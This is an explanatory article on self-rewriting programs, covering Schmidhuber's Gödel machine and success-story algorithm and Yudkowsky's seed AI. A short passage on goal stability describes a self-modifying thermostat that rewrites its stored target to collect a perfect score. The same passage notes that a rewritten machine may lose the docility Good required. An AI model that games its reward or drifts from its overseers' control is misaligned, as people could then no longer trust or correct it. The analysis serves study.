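# Proof-based and insight-based self-improvement: the Gödel machine and seed AI

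## Two plans for programs that improve their own code

A self-improving program changes its own code to do its work better. Around 2000, two writers turned this old idea into designs that share little apart from that aim. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed seed AI, a program that would rewrite itself because it understood what its parts were for.

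Both plans began as designs on paper and have influenced later work for many years. Logicians have used the Gödel machine to study whether a program can trust a rewritten version of itself. In 2025 and 2026, programmers built coding agents that rewrite themselves and keep the versions that score well on tests. These agents are language models with tools to read, edit and run code.

### Code, scores and proofs

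Source code is the text of the instructions a programmer writes for a computer to carry out. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses a thermostat as an example. One version of its code turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74. This keeps the room near 73, though the number 73 may not appear in the code. Another version stores 73 as "target temperature" and works from that, so a programmer or another program can find the number and change it. Even this version may not describe how it keeps the room at 73 or what a heater is.

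Self-modification means a running program changes its own code, including the code that makes the changes. A thermostat modifies itself if it replaces the routine that decides when to heat, but not if it only lowers its stored target at night. If it can also replace the routine that does the replacing, it can modify itself without limit. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from the early 1980s, was a crude working example. It consisted mostly of heuristics, or rules of thumb, written as small pieces of code. Some heuristics spliced and altered others, including the ones that did the altering. Many of the results crashed, and Eurisko discarded those and continued. Yudkowsky called it, "in a sense", the first attempt at a seed AI, though one with no general intelligence.

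Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one. Suppose a program that controls a room's heating spends ten hours searching its own code for a speed-up. If it finds a faster way to control the heating, the next search still takes ten hours, but if it doubles the speed of the search itself, the next search of the same size takes five. This process may not accelerate, because the difficulty of finding further improvements can grow faster than the program's skill at finding them.

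A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes, so it can be used to measure whether one version of a program is better than another. A system with a utility function acts to make its expected score as high as possible. Suppose a thermostat earns one point for every hour the room is comfortable, and it has ten hours left to run. With its present code, it will certainly earn 8 points. A rewrite has a 90% chance of working and earning all 10 points, and a 10% chance of crashing and earning none. The expected utility of the rewrite is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. This is more than 8, so the thermostat should make the rewrite. If the chance of a crash were 25%, the expected utility would be 7.5, and the thermostat should keep its present code.

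Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, writes the same idea for a machine that lives through a series of time steps:

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward that the machine receives at step $\tau$, $T$ is the last step of its life, $s$ is its internal state, and $Env$ is the state of its surroundings. $E_\mu$ is the expectation, the same weighted average as in the thermostat's case, taken over a probability distribution $\mu$ that describes how the surroundings react. The machine may know only a set of candidates that includes $\mu$. The utility is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, given its current state and that of its surroundings. Time spent on computation, including deciding whether to rewrite, counts against the utility. Schmidhuber allows other formulas, such as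 one based on the worst case instead of the average.

An axiom is a statement that a proof can assume. A Gödel machine's axioms describe its hardware, code, environment and utility function, and they can be very simple. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the instruction pointer, which is the number that identifies the processor's next instruction, goes up by one at every step unless it has reached its maximum or a jump is due. In another, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-digit input is 11.

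A formal proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. Take a machine whose pointer stands at 5 at step 10, with no jump due at step 10 or step 11. The axiom about the pointer then yields a proof about the future:

1. At step 10 the pointer stands at 5 and no jump is due (given).
2. At step 11 the pointer stands at 6 (from line 1 and the axiom).
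3. At step 12 the pointer stands at 7 (from line 2, the axiom, and the fact that no jump is due at step 11).

A few lines of code can check this proof without any insight, by comparing each step with the rules. If every step follows the rules and the axioms are true of the machine, the last line is true. A proof that a rewrite raises expected utility has the same form, but it has vastly more lines, and its axioms include some about probability and reward.

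The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 found a way to encode statements, and the procedures that prove them, as whole numbers. A formula about numbers could then also be about proofs, and even about whether it could itself be proved. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber traces his design to this step, since a program that proves things about its own code needs the same kind of self-reference. Gödel also showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and a Gödel machine must therefore skip any improvement whose value it cannot prove.

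### From Good's remark to a shared volume

The best-known argument for expecting large gains from self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

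Good's short argument leaves the mechanism open. His machine designs machines but need not edit itself. He gave no procedure for telling a better design from a worse one, and he thought that building the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Yudkowsky explains Good's phrase as the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself, which is narrower than what Good wrote. In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber says that Gödel machines formalize Good's informal remarks "in a certain sense". The qualification matters because a Gödel machine is not guaranteed to produce an explosion. For some environments and utility functions, it will never find a rewrite that it can prove useful.

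Yudkowsky's plan came first. On 7 September 1998 he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* on a mailing list. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, described the text as a "fairly massive tome" that was about half complete. Its alternative titles included *The Art of Seed AIs* and *Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences*, and its table of contents already had entries on goal systems and self-awareness. In another early message he defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. The AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to invent nanotechnology and build more hardware.

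*Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* followed on 18 May 2000. In it, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," but added that the published part was only a beginning. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out the steps towards what he called the Singularity, the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, with a seed AI as the way to get there. In a notice about the Singularity Institute's charitable status, Yudkowsky gave its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond the human level.

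Two longer texts appeared in 2001. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* set out the theory of how such a mind might work. *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky formally launched on 15 June, took that theory as background and discussed how to design an AI's goals so that it benefits people and continues to do so after it has changed itself. The engineering was at a much earlier stage than the theory. In August, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed the first targets, which were to get the parts working in isolation and then working together to produce one thought that the programmers had choreographed in advance.

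*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002, is the most academic statement of the plan. Most of it concerns how general intelligence works, and the last part covers self-improvement. These proportions match Yudkowsky's (2002) guess in *Re* that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it Friendly.

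Schmidhuber released the first version of his Gödel machine report on 25 September 2003 and the fifth in December 2006. He complained that people had to do the important part of machine learning. Existing learning algorithms could improve a limited kind of behaviour through experience, but the algorithms themselves stayed as their programmers had written them. A person had to invent any better algorithm and prove that it was better. Schmidhuber wanted the machine to do all of this, "including the proof search".

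Both plans appear in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection that Springer published in 2007. It contains a version of the Gödel machine report, beginning on page 199, and *Levels of Organization*, beginning on page 389. The editors, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), gathered work aimed at programs that can solve many kinds of problems, as opposed to programs that only play chess or diagnose diseases. They valued the work of Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter as an abstract mathematical account of general intelligence, though not in itself a practical way to build it. They described Yudkowsky's chapter as starting from a "maverick cognitive science theory" and drawing a design from it. They also observed that approaches that contradict one another so often cannot all be right, and that many of their authors must be badly wrong somewhere.

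The two chapters disagree at least about the nature of intelligence. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) blamed the past failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain all thought. Deduction was one of the candidates he rejected. He compared the mind to a body, whose many specialised organs depend on one another, so that removing one can stop the whole. He wrote this before the Gödel machine report appeared, so he was not replying to Schmidhuber, but it is hard to think of a purer example of what he was warning against than a universal problem solver built around a search for proofs. A Gödel machine can start with almost any problem-solving routine, however poor, because the proof search is meant to replace it.

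Later usage has blurred the difference. *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines the term as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. A Gödel machine fits that definition but not Yudkowsky's original one, which requires the AI to understand its code. The original definition is therefore the useful one for telling the designs apart.

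### Four questions for a self-rewriting program

Designs this different can be compared by asking four questions that apply to any program that rewrites itself, whether it works by proof, insight or trial and error.

1. What proposes a rewrite? Something has to produce the new code before anyone can judge it. In Eurisko, heuristics did this by splicing and altering other heuristics. A program could also run through all possible changes in order, or work backwards from a fault that it has found in itself.

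2. What accepts it? The acceptance test is the rule that decides whether the program keeps a proposed rewrite. It may be a proof, a measurement, a statistical test or a judgement. A lax test lets in changes that do harm, perhaps to the test itself, while a strict one turns away changes that would have helped.

3. What does it cost to find one? Good rewrites are rare among possible ones. A piece of code only 100 bits long has $2^{100}$ possible replacements of the same length, about $10^{30}$, so no program can try them all. Any workable design has to narrow the search, and it pays for that in computing time, in human labour, or in knowledge that somebody must supply beforehand.

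4. What keeps the goals fixed? If a program can change all of its code, it can change the part that holds its goals. Imagine that the thermostat earns its points for every hour in which the room matches the stored target. It could then copy the current room temperature into the target and collect a perfect score in a freezing house. A rewrite can also leave the stated goal untouched and damage the code that applies it. Good's proviso about a docile machine depends on this question, since docility in the first version is of little use if the tenth has lost it.

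## Schmidhuber's earlier learners, which kept rewrites that raised reward

Schmidhuber had worked on self-modifying programs for sixteen years before he published the Gödel machine, but his learners of the 1990s proved nothing about their rewrites. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, describes both these learners and the Gödel machine as self-modifying code in a framework that lets only "useful" changes survive. For a Gödel machine, "useful" means that it has proved a change will be beneficial before making it, whereas the earlier learners made the change first and kept it for as long as reward came in faster than before. A neural network that Schmidhuber described in 1993 instead followed a gradient, a calculation of how small changes to its settings would affect its errors.

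### Evolving the evolver, and a network that edits its weights

Schmidhuber's oldest design, in his diploma thesis, extends the genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm keeps a pool of candidate programs, makes new ones by random mutation and by splicing old ones (crossover), and favours those that perform best. He and two colleagues had used one to evolve small programs in the language Prolog. People had fixed the methods of mutation and crossover in advance, and he wanted to evolve those too. In his meta-evolution, also called meta-genetic programming, a second pool holds programs that modify the programs in the first, and they earn reward when the first pool's programs do better. A third pool modifies the second, and so on without limit.

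In a set of slides, Schmidhuber (2017) labelled his thesis "First concrete RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. But in the thesis itself, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) conceded that the few results from its second design, a small language that could extend itself, did not show concrete cases of self-reference. He thought his computers were clearly too weak for that.

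The 1993 design is a neural network, which computes by passing numbers along weighted connections. Normally a fixed outside procedure adjusts the weights. Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, described a network that can also adjust them itself. Every connection has an address. The network can output an address and receive the weight stored there as an input. It can also output a second address, $mod$, together with an amount, $\Delta$, and the weight at that address then changes by that amount:

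$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\, g\!\left(\lVert adr(w_{ij}) - mod(t) \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $adr(w_{ij})$ is its address. The function $g$ is 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 when they do not, so the network can change one weight and leave the rest almost unchanged. The weights that produce $mod$ and $\Delta$ have addresses too, so the network can also change how it changes itself.

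An outside procedure still sets the starting weights. It calculates how the total error over a training sequence depends on each starting weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, explained that some part of the learning rule has to stay fixed, because something must always favour changes that lead to better results. He also identified a serious weakness in the procedure, which is that it discards the network's final weights after each sequence and so loses any changes the network made to itself.

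The method also requires a lot of computation. The work per time step grows as $n^2 \log n$, where $n$ is the number of connections, so even a network with 1,000 connections needs about ten million operations per step. Schmidhuber called the design a "thought experiment" and reported no trials. According to Synced's *Toward Self-Improving Neural Networks* (2022), practical studies were lacking until his team built a scalable version almost thirty years later.

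### How the success-story algorithm works

Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, criticized how both designs assigned credit. The thesis had no convincing method for crediting a change with its long-run effects, and the network needed training sequences it could repeat exactly. He now assumed a program that runs only once, without restarts, in which an early change may matter mainly because of the later changes it makes possible. His rule for such a program became known as the success-story algorithm.

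The part of the program that can change is called its policy. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) tested one version on arithmetic in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. In this version, the program has a row of numbered cells, and the policy is a table giving the probability of each possible instruction in each cell. A pointer moves along the row, and at each stop the program randomly draws an instruction according to that cell's probabilities and carries it out. All instructions start out equally likely, so the program at first behaves at random.

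Most instructions do ordinary work, such as adding two numbers, but one, IncProb, raises a chosen probability by 15% and rescales the others in the same cell. IncProb has its own probabilities in the table, so the program can make its edits more or less frequent, or concentrate them on certain cells. In *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph use the term "self-modifying policy" for a policy that contains its own learning algorithm in this way. No probability may fall below 0.001, so no instruction disappears for good.

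Another instruction, EndSelfMod, ends a batch of edits and sets how many rewards must arrive before the next test. The program needs some control over the timing because rewards may come late, and because two edits may help together even if each would do harm alone.

The bookkeeping uses a stack, a list in which the program adds and removes entries only at the top. Some entries are old probabilities. Others are checkpoints, each of which records a time and the total reward up to that time. The procedure runs as follows:

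1. Before each edit, save the old probabilities on the stack.
2. When a test is due, calculate the average reward per step since the newest checkpoint, and since the checkpoint below it. If there is none below, use the average since the program's life began.
3. If the first average is higher, keep everything, add a new checkpoint and carry on.
4. If it is not, restore the probabilities saved since the newest checkpoint, remove that checkpoint, and go back to step 2.

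A program with no checkpoints left simply adds one. After every test, the surviving checkpoints $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n$ satisfy

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_2)}{t-v_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_n)}{t-v_n}$$

where $t$ is the current time and $R(t)$ is the total reward so far. In words, the later the checkpoint from which you start counting, the faster reward has come in since.

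Suppose a program has collected 30 points by step 100. It has checkpoints at step 40, when it had 8 points, and step 80, when it had 25.

| Counting from | Points since | Steps since | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Step 40 | 22 | 60 | 0.37 |
| Step 80 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |

The last rate is lower than the one above it, so the program undoes the edits it has made since step 80. It then compares 0.37 with 0.30 and keeps the edits made between steps 40 and 80. If no more points arrive after step 100, then by step 150 the average since step 40 has fallen to 22/110 and the average over the program's whole life to 30/150. Both are 0.20, so a test then removes the older edits too.

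The edits that followed step 40 get credit for everything the program has earned since, including what it earned thanks to later edits. An edit that earns no reward of its own can therefore be kept if it leads to better edits, which is what recursive self-improvement requires. The time spent making and testing edits also counts, because it is part of $t$.

### Experiments with mazes and arithmetic

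Schmidhuber tested the method on a grid of 9 by 6 fields, seven of them blocked. The program moved an agent around the grid. Each time the agent reached the goal, the program received 100 points and the agent went back to the start. The program could sense whether each of the four neighbouring fields was free, but not where the agent was. Such a maze is partially observable because different places give the same input, so the program needs some form of memory to tell them apart.

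An average trip took 12,637 steps with the editing instructions switched off, and 79.7 with them on after a billion steps. Progress was uneven. The record for the shortest trip stayed at 83 steps for over five million steps, much longer than the program had run before reaching it. Then six new records within about 2.4 million steps brought it down to 32, and by the end it was 22.

The improvement is large, but a program without editing instructions cannot learn at all, so the comparison does not show whether it helped the program to change how it edits itself. Another task in the same report, in which the program had to write the right number into each of 30 variables, provides more direct evidence. At one point, 13 of the 167 saved changes had altered the probabilities of the editing instructions themselves. Schmidhuber presented these runs as illustrations and did not claim statistical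 significance.

A method called Levin search solved the largest maze in the 1997 paper, with 39 by 38 fields, on its own, so the result is not evidence for the success-story algorithm. Levin search tries candidate programs, giving likelier ones more time, and doubles the time limits with each phase. It found a shortest path of 127 steps after about 97 million steps of search. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, did not solve the maze within a billion steps when its inputs were ambiguous.

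Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm in a 23 by 23 maze with seven goals at increasing distances. The agent had to find the nearest four goals in each of ten rounds, then five in each of the next ten, and so on up to seven. They ran an adaptive Levin search with and without the success-story algorithm. This search raises the probabilities of the instructions in every successful program, so that later searches try similar programs sooner. In some runs they reset the probabilities whenever they added a goal, and in others they kept them.

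| Probabilities when a goal is added | Success-story algorithm | Total steps (thousands) | Changes still in force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | No | 1,670 | 377 |
| Reset | Yes | 1,050 | 61 |
| Carried over | No | 1,820 | 996 |
| Carried over | Yes | 873 | 63 |

Carrying over what the search had learned made the whole run slower without the success-story algorithm, but saved time with it. For example, the simplest program that reached the fifth goal ended in an ordinary turn, and the search became too strongly biased towards programs of that kind. The sixth goal needed a jump instruction in the same place. While the search failed to reach this goal, time passed without reward, and the success-story algorithm undid recent changes until jumps were likely enough again.

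The comparison is fair in that the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method. But the rule for raising probabilities was fixed, so the program did not rewrite its own way of learning, and the maze tested only how well the algorithm discards harmful changes made by an ordinary learner.

In the arithmetic experiment, the program had to compute $x+y$, then $x+y-z$, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of $x+y-z$, with the harder functions phased in gradually. After about 100 million trials it computed the eighth power almost perfectly, using two subtractions and three multiplications. Random search would have needed about $10^{17}$ trials, though it would not have had the easier problems to learn from first. The program made about 500,000 edits to itself and kept about 200. It made far more edits soon after the start than near the end, when there was little left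 to learn. The program seems to have learned when to edit itself, but the researchers admitted that it was hard to find out how far this went.

The hardest task involved two agents in a space of 600 by 500 pixels. One agent had to fetch a key and open a door for the other. The other then had to fetch a second key and open a second door before either could reach the goal. Over four simulations, the average time to reach the goal fell by a factor of 60. Several variants of Q-learning could not solve the task.

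### What past reward cannot show

In the worked example, the program undoes its latest edits because reward slowed down after step 80. The edits may have caused the slowdown, or the environment may have become harder at step 80 and the edits kept reward from slowing even more. The program would measure the same rewards and undo the edits in either case. Schmidhuber openly accepted that the program tries each change only once, that it "will never have a proof" that the change caused the gain, and that an apparent success may be a fluke. The method assumes that edits which have survived every test so far will remain useful until the next one.

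cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, a small re-implementation, uses a 5 by 5 maze in which the goal moves to a new corner three times, and an ordinary gradient method in place of a self-modifying policy. Over ten runs, the agent reached the goal in 83% of its late attempts with the success-story algorithm and 70% without it. An agent that started from scratch for each corner reached it every time. Reward always fell at first when the goal moved, so the criterion, applied strictly, discarded too much. The programmer had to exempt each change from testing for its first 200 steps. The maze is tiny and easy to relearn, so these results are weak evidence about harder problems, where starting again would take longer.

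A second problem is that the program can restore its old probabilities but can't undo what a rewrite did to the world. Suppose a thermostat tries a rewrite on a winter night that mistakenly switches off the heating, and the pipes freeze and burst. Its reward drops and it goes back to the old code, but the pipes are still burst. The success-story algorithm detects a bad rewrite only after the damage is done, and some damage would stop the program from ever running again.

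The program can also influence its own acceptance test by using EndSelfMod to delay the comparison of averages, which protects its latest edits for a while. It cannot rewrite the comparison rule itself. The delay counts against those edits if reward stays low, and the minimum probabilities keep the expected delay finite. Schmidhuber and colleagues still could not say how quickly a program would improve, and they did not expect the method to help in environments where reward keeps falling whatever the program does.

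The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 went back to measurement, using benchmark tasks that can be rerun. A program with a single life has no such tasks. In the Gödel machine paper, Schmidhuber points out that fully testing how much reward a behaviour brings over a lifetime would take the whole lifetime, so the program could test only one candidate. He wanted to replace such tests, wherever possible, with proofs of their outcomes. A program can check a finished proof quickly, before changing anything.

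## How the Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

One part of a Gödel machine's program interacts with the outside world and earns reward. At the same time, the rest searches for a rewrite of the program and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. Until the search succeeds, the machine behaves like an ordinary program that spends some of its time searching. Once it has a proof, it switches to the new code, which may overwrite all of the old software, including the search.

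### State, software and goal

The machine lives through steps $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$, and it may or may not know $T$ in advance. Schmidhuber writes its whole condition at any step as one string of bits, the state $s$. On an ordinary computer, $s$ covers everything in storage and in the processor's registers. A fixed rule $F$, which stands for the hardware, turns each state into the next:

$$s(t) = F(s(t-1), Env(t-1))$$

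As before, $Env$ is the state of the surroundings. A rewrite cannot change $F$, though the machine could build a better computer out of materials around it. With 100 years to live and a hard problem to solve, it might prove that the first ten years are best spent on faster hardware. Everything else about its behaviour depends on the bits in $s$, and some stretches of $s$ have names:

| Name | Contents | What can change it at the start |
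|---|---|---|
| $time$ | The number of the current step | The hardware |
| $x$ | The latest input | The surroundings, when a program asks for input |
| $y$ | The output, such as signals to a robot's motors | The problem solver |
| $p$ | The software | Only the program in $switchprog$ |
| $switchprog$ | A program that would carry out the proposed rewrite | The proof search |
| $proof$ | The proof under construction | The proof search |
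| $switchbit$ | 0, or 1 once the machine has committed itself to the rewrite | One instruction, check() |

The initial software, $p(1)$, contains a problem solver, $e(1)$, that computes outputs from inputs and can use any existing method. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* suggests Q-learning, which performed poorly in the maze experiments. The solver gets a fixed share of the computing time, and the proof searcher gets the rest. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink, who was building a Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's group, describes the parts as a Solver, a Searcher and a Scheduler that divides the time between them. The Scheduler is also software, so one of the simplest possible rewrites changes only the shares.

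The goal is the utility function $u$ from the first section, which is the reward expected from now until the end of the machine's life. Reward already collected doesn't count, since no choice can change it. The success-story algorithm, by contrast, used only past reward. The machine's actions may affect when its life ends. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and earns reward in proportion to how long it lives. It dies after 100 years at most, or earlier if it runs out of petrol or falls off a cliff, so a rewrite that makes it better at finding petrol raises $u$ by lengthening its expected life.

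### Six kinds of axiom

The machine can prove only what follows from its axioms and its observations. The axioms are part of $p(1)$, and Schmidhuber sorts them into six kinds.

- Hardware axioms describe $F$, that is, how each instruction changes the state. The rule about the instruction pointer in the first section is one of these.
- Reward axioms give the value of inputs and the cost of computations and physical actions. A robot might lose points for bumping into an obstacle. They also define how rewards and costs add up over a life.
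- Environment axioms contain whatever the programmers know about how the surroundings respond to outputs. They can be very weak, for instance that the surroundings follow some probability distribution that a computer could calculate. At the other extreme, they can predict everything that will happen.
- Uncertainty axioms are the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and statistics, plus rules for handling strings of bits. With their help the machine can prove statements about chances. In one example, a certain pattern in storage and input implies that at some point in the next 15,597 steps, the probability of a particular input will exceed 99.8%.
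- Initial state axioms give the contents of storage at step 1, such as that bits 7 to 9 were 010. They can describe the whole of the original software.
- Utility axioms define $u$.

Only the environment axioms require much judgement. A programmer can copy the hardware axioms from the processor's manual and the uncertainty axioms from a textbook, but has to decide how much to assume about the environment. The machine can prove few rewrites useful if those assumptions are weak, but strong assumptions may be wrong.

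### A program that contains its own description

The initial state axioms describe the software, and the software includes the axioms. This looks like an infinite regress, in which the description must contain a description of itself, and so on for ever. Schmidhuber dismisses the problem in a short note: some programs can print themselves. An English sentence can do the same trick:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

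Anyone who follows this instruction produces the entire text, including the instruction. The text contains one phrase, which the reader uses twice, first as plain words and then as a quotation. It does not contain a complete smaller copy of itself.

The axioms of a Gödel machine need only include a routine that can reconstruct the software's original bits and produce a statement such as "bits 7 to 9 were 010" when one is needed for a proof. They do not have to store a second copy of the software with a third copy inside it. Schmidhuber does not require a complete description, because many theorems about the machine's behaviour hold without one.

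The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this, the recursion theorem. Roughly, if a program can perform a task on any program text it is given, some program can perform that task on its own text. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the theorem as a standard tool for building programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a self-describing program of Kleene's kind and turns it into a Gödel machine by replacing the parts that evaluate and make changes, and by adding axioms and a utility function. Self-description is the easier half of the design, since a program can have it without proving anything. In that paper's construction the axioms and utility function are read-only data, whereas Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite both, provided that it first proves the rewrite worthwhile by its current axioms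 and utility function.

### Six instructions for building a proof

The searcher runs short programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and each of them builds up a proof as it runs. A proof technique can read any part of the state, including the searcher's code. It can write to a scratch area, which the searcher clears before each new attempt. To affect the proof or the proposed rewrite, it has to use one of six special instructions:

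1. get-axiom(n) adds the $n$th axiom to the proof.
2. apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the $k$th rule of inference to lines $m$ and $n$ of the proof, and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those lines, the machine stops the proof technique.
3. delete-theorem(m) removes line $m$ to free storage. Later steps can no longer use that line.
4. set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits $m$ to $n$ of the scratch area into $switchprog$, where they become the proposed rewrite.
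5. state2theorem(m, n) reads bits $m$ to $n$ of the state and adds a line that records what they were and when.
6. check() tests whether the last line is a target theorem, meaning a statement that the rewrite is worth making now. If it is, and there is still time, check() starts the rewrite.

Three of these instructions can add a line to $proof$: one adds only axioms, one only valid consequences of earlier lines, and one only observations. Even if a proof technique is a random jumble of instructions, every line it leaves in $proof$ follows from the axioms and observations. Because an invalid proof can never get into $proof$, check() looks only at the form of the last line and does not have to go back through the argument. Deleting a line is safe because whatever followed from it was already established.

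This protection assumes that the hardware works. An electrical fault could flip a bit in a proof and turn a true line into a false one. For error-prone hardware, Schmidhuber proposes a version of the machine that treats its hardware as probabilistic, so each line of a proof holds only with a stated probability.

The state2theorem instruction is the unusual one because it lets the machine use its observations in proofs. No axiom implies what a camera will show at step 5,000, but once the image is in storage, the machine can add it to a proof as a fact. It can also add the results of its own computations, which helps because running a program is sometimes faster than deriving its output.

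Reading its own state is difficult for the machine because reading changes the state. For example, the instruction pointer changes with every instruction of the routine that tries to read it. So state2theorem first checks whether the requested bits would stay constant, and does nothing if they would not. Reading also takes time. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a proof technique calls state2theorem at step 7,770,000 and gets back a line about step 7,775,555, because checking the bits and reading the clock took 5,555 steps.

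Steunebrink had to deal with this in practice. He told Muehlhauser that automated reasoning methods commonly assume that their data stay fixed while they work, and that this assumption fails when the data include the reasoner's own changing state. Sleight, the programming system he built as a platform for a Gödel machine, normally pauses a process while another one inspects it. It splits the work into blocks so small that, on an average desktop computer, an inspection could start at about 50 million points each second.

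### The target theorem

A target theorem has this form:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big]$$

The sign $\oplus$ means "with this bit set to this value". Both sides describe the same machine in the same surroundings at step $t_1$, and differ only in $switchbit$. The inequality means that the machine can expect more reward from step $t_1$ onwards if it hands control to $switchprog$ than if it keeps running its present software, including its search for other rewrites.

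The theorem has to name a step because the value of a rewrite depends on when it happens. A rewrite that takes ten steps and brings its benefits slowly may be worth making at step 100 of a 1,000-step life, but pointless at step 990. Recognising a target theorem and acting on it also takes time, so $t_1$ has to lie a little in the future. If check() cannot set $switchbit$ before $t_1$, it stops, and the machine has to find another proof for a later step. Otherwise it sets $switchbit$ to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed, and starts $switchprog$. Nothing else in the initial software can set the bit or start the rewrite, and nothing can stop the process once the bit is 1.

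Schmidhuber sketches one way for a proof technique to derive the target theorem. It first proves a prediction about the near future, for example that at step $t_1$ the variable $switchprog$ will hold a certain program and $p$ will still be the original software. It then proves that switching is better in any such state. One rule of inference combines these two results into the target theorem.

The machine only has to prove which of the two utilities is larger; it does not have to calculate either one. Suppose a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine in the proof searcher and takes a tiny fraction of the machine's life to carry out. It may be easy to prove that the rewrite is a net gain without calculating how much reward the machine will earn with or without it.

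### A worked example with a lever

*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes an easy case in which the machine's best action is to press a lever repeatedly. Its initial problem solver is AIXI(t,l), a very general agent designed by Marcus Hutter, which must complete an enormous set-up phase before it does anything useful. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine would do better to abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever. The paper gives no figures for this case.

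Suppose the machine runs for 1,000 steps. Its old policy earns 0.1 points a step, pulling the lever earns 1 point a step, and switching takes 10 steps with no points earned. Suppose the axioms also imply that nothing earns more than 1 point a step, that the old policy will keep earning 0.1, and that no switch can take fewer than 10 steps.

At step 100 the machine has 900 steps left. If it switches now, it spends 10 of them on the switch and 890 at the lever, and earns 890 points. If it switches $d$ steps later, it earns

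$$0.1d + (900 - d - 10) = 890 - 0.9d$$

If the machine never switches, it earns 0.1 × 900 = 90 points. It loses 0.9 points for every step it delays, so switching at once beats switching later or never. No other rewrite the searcher might find could earn more than 1 point a step or take effect in fewer than 10 steps, so the proof covers every later alternative without listing any of them.

Without the assumption about switching time, the proof gets harder. Suppose a quicker rewrite might need only 5 steps. If the machine waits $d$ steps for it, it earns 895 − 0.9$d$, which is more than 890 when $d$ is 5 or less. To justify switching now, the machine would have to prove that its searcher will not find the quicker rewrite in the next five steps. It can prove such statements about its own search routine only because its axioms describe its own software.

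### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem generalises the lever example. It applies to any utility function that can be written as a formula, provided the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be derived from them. The theorem states that whenever a target theorem leads the machine to rewrite itself, making that rewrite immediately has a higher utility than continuing the search until it finds another.

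The proof is short. At step $t_1$ the machine can either start $switchprog$ or leave $switchbit$ at 0. If it leaves the bit at 0, the old software keeps running and searching, and may carry out a better rewrite when it finds one. The value of the second option therefore includes whatever the machine stands to gain from later rewrites, of which there may be infinitely many. If waiting for one of them were worth more than switching now, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

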